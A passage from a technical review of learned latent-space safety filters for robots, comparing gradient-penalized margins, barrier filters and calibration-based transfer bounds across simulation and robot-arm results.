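$$\lambda_W\big(\mathbb E_{\text{failed}}[\ell(z)]-\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}[\ell(z)]\big)+\lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb E\big[(\|\nabla\ell(\hat z)\|-\beta)^2\big]+\lambda_{\text{sign}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{sign}},$$

with $\delta=0$ in the last term. (They print $\mathcal L_{\text{sign}}$ with a minimum in place of the maximum, which would leave misclassified frames without a penalty.)

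The first term pushes safe and failed frames apart. It comes from Wasserstein GANs, a method for training image generators that uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

The second term, the gradient penalty, is computed at a random point $\hat z$ on the straight line between a sampled safe latent state and a sampled failed one. It penalizes any difference between the slope of $\ell$ at $\hat z$ and the target $\beta$, so it discourages both the steep drop and the flat regions. The last term is needed to put the zero of $\ell$ at the boundary between the labels, because adding a constant to $\ell$ doesn't change the other two terms.

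The target slope was 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on a robot arm. The researchers chose it from the network's average gradient at the start of training, so it has no physical meaning. At a slope of 0.1, the margin changes by 1 over a latent distance of 10.

### Results in simulation

In the simulation, a Dubins car had to avoid two circular obstacles using camera images and its heading. Without a filter, its policy avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs. The table compares the penalized margin with the original classifier, which had $\delta=0.75$. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The turn rate ranges from −2 to 2, and the average correction includes only the steps where a filter intervened.

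| | No penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step change in margin, average over runs | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Failed states classified as safe, share of all states | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| Safe states classified as failed, share of all states | 2.5% | 0.60% |
| Switching filter: safe runs | 97% | 100% |
| Switching filter: average correction | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Barrier filter: safe runs | 97% | 100% |
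| Barrier filter: average correction | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The penalty made the margin smoother, reducing its one-step change by 86%. Without the penalty, that change was 1.2, which is most of the drop from 0.75 to −0.75 that the original loss requires.

The F1 score improved because the classifier raised fewer false alarms. However, it missed about 7% of failed states, up from about 5%, and missing a failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The filters' safety rates show no harm from this, but a difference of three runs in 100 is too small to show a benefit either.

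Nakamura and colleagues report that barrier filtering reduced the average correction by 45% with the penalty and by 13% without it, compared with switching filters that used the same margins. But the penalty had made the switching filter's corrections larger. With barrier filtering, the penalty reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, or 15%. With $\alpha=0.7$ instead of 0.95, both barrier filters averaged 1.3.

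### Results on a robot arm

The hardware test gives stronger evidence for the penalty. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets, following a policy deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe grasps. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. A trial was a stall if the robot spilled nothing but never lifted the bag.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
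| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, with penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, no penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The last two rows differ only in how the margin was trained, so the penalty accounts for the increase from 38% to 80%. The gain is in task performance, since no filter allowed a spill. Even if the 60 trials were independent, zero spills would be compatible with a spill rate of up to about 5%.

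The researchers also trained the safety value on a mixture of runs from the safety policy and the ordinary policy, because the filter has to evaluate actions that the safety policy would rarely take. A smooth margin was not enough by itself. In a separate test that forced an unsafe lift, a filter with the gradient penalty but without this mixture spilled in 20% of trials.

### Pre-trained vision models and a signed barrier

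Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, add a gradient penalty to the ordinary classification loss, without the Wasserstein term. They compare encoders but don't test a version without the penalty, so their results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

The learned margin's correlation with true distances from the simulator was mostly above 0.9 for a Dubins car. In CARLA, the correlation for one encoder was 0.24 with its weights fixed and 0.60 after further training. A high correlation does not limit the margin's slope, because multiplying the margin by 100 also multiplies its slope by 100 but leaves the correlation unchanged.

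Good classification didn't guarantee a good filter either. Only one of the filtering tasks, in which a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl, used the learned margin to train the filter, because the others had true distances. On this task, filters using encoders with further training averaged from 0.42 to 8.10 unsafe states per episode, compared with 4.98 for the unfiltered policy.

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, replace a collision classifier with a signed barrier $B$ and use no gradient penalty. The planner searches for arm movements in a seven-dimensional latent space. Two loss terms require $B\ge1$ on safe configurations and $B\le-1$ on colliding ones. A third term requires $B$ to keep at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its value from one planning step to the next. If a proposed step breaks this rule, the planner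 corrects it by moving along the gradient of $B$.

With one fixed obstacle, the planner reached its goal without a collision in 75.6% of 500 scenarios, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. Part of this gain may come from the correction step, which the classifier version lacked. With random obstacles, the planner's success rate fell to 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for the original classifier planner under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to insufficient training data and the use of training paths from a planner that ignored obstacles.

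The loss may also contribute. Removing the classifier's final sigmoid avoids one source of flat gradients, but the first two terms still require a drop of 2 between neighbouring safe and colliding configurations. As printed, the third term also applies to steps that enter an obstacle, where it requires a positive $B$ at a configuration for which the second term requires −1.

### What distances and labels leave out

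A gradient penalty is an average over sampled points, so it doesn't certify a Lipschitz constant. If one sampled point in 10,000 has a slope of 5, which is 50 times the target of 0.1, it adds only 0.0024 to the average. The sampled points lie on straight lines between encoded images, so they can also miss latent states that the robot visits.

A margin of 0.3 has no physical unit, and states that are close in latent space may be far apart physically. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *AnySafe* that raw similarity between latent states was often a poor match for people's idea of similar failures, so they trained another network to improve the match.

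In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a ball rolling through a maze with a block that appears only in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. In the world model's latent space, the median distance within a pair was about 1/100,000 of the median distance between unsafe scenes from different pairs. The calibrated filter on this latent space separated none of the pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share separated to only 10%, while a separate encoder trained on the labels alone reached 86%.

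Sometimes the camera doesn't capture the relevant information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot lift a pan of wax before it overheated. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but always succeeded when an infrared camera was added. A simple classifier on the ordinary camera's encoded images was 87% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe frames equally, was only 63%.

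The labels also determine where the margin is zero. In another of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a spill counted as a failure only when more than five grains of rice were visible, so a frame showing four spilled grains was labelled safe. Labelling mistakes also move this boundary, as they do for label-preserving discrete encoders.

### Evidence that would support a transfer bound

The lack of a physical unit is less of a problem for transfer than it seems, because the Lipschitz constant and the model error can both use latent distance, and changes of scale cancel out, as they did for a formula with one atom. An engineer can measure the error by encoding real frames and comparing the encodings with the model's predictions.

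The Lipschitz constant has to come from analyzing the trained network, for instance with the layer-by-layer bounds that Badings and colleagues tighten. It must hold everywhere between the real and predicted latent states. If the guarantee concerns the safety value, the network that computes it needs its own constant and a proof that it satisfies the barrier condition.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a transfer theorem for this case. Suppose a barrier has Lipschitz constant $L$ and keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its value per step on the model, and the model's latent error is at most $e$ per step. Then, on the real system, the barrier never falls below $-Le/(1-\alpha)$ if it starts above that level. With the car's settings of $\alpha=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, and a proven Lipschitz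 constant of 0.1, the buffer $\epsilon$ would cover latent errors up to 0.1 per step.

The theorem also requires that no unsafe state shares a latent state with the region the barrier certifies. *Latent Safety Filters* replaces this condition with an extra margin, the fiber defect, which measures how far true safety can fall among states with the same latent state. In its test with a pole balanced on a cart, safety was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the ends. Training the encoder to preserve the cart's position reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03 but slightly increased the average model error. A small model error is therefore poor evidence that the encoder has kept the information that matters for safety. Estimating the defect requires a numerical measure of true safety, which is not available for spills.

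With labels alone, conformal prediction can bound how often the margin misses a failure. Let $\tau$ be a threshold such that, among runs that fail, the margin at the first failed frame exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta_2$. Suppose also that the real and predicted latent states are more than $e$ apart at some step with probability at most $\delta_1$. If a real run fails and neither of these events occurs, the model's margin must have fallen to $\tau+Le$ or lower. Therefore

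$$P(\text{real run fails})\ \le\ P\Big(\min_t\ell(\hat z_t)\le\tau+Le\Big)+\delta_1+\delta_2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the model's latent state at step $t$. For example, let $L=0.1$, $e=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$. If the model's margin falls to 0.10 or below in 3% of runs and both $\delta$s are 2%, the real failure probability is at most 7%.

Calibration for $\delta_2=2\%$ needs at least 49 failed runs, which must resemble the failures the deployed robot would cause. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left calibration on the planner's actions to future work. Correctly labelled calibration data can compensate for some mistakes in training. The filters' training labels had omitted contacts during a push, but after calibration with corrected labels, each filter accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, as intended.

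A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of failure. The filter on the world model's latent space accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. If blocks were more common in use than in the calibration data, the 2% guarantee would no longer apply.
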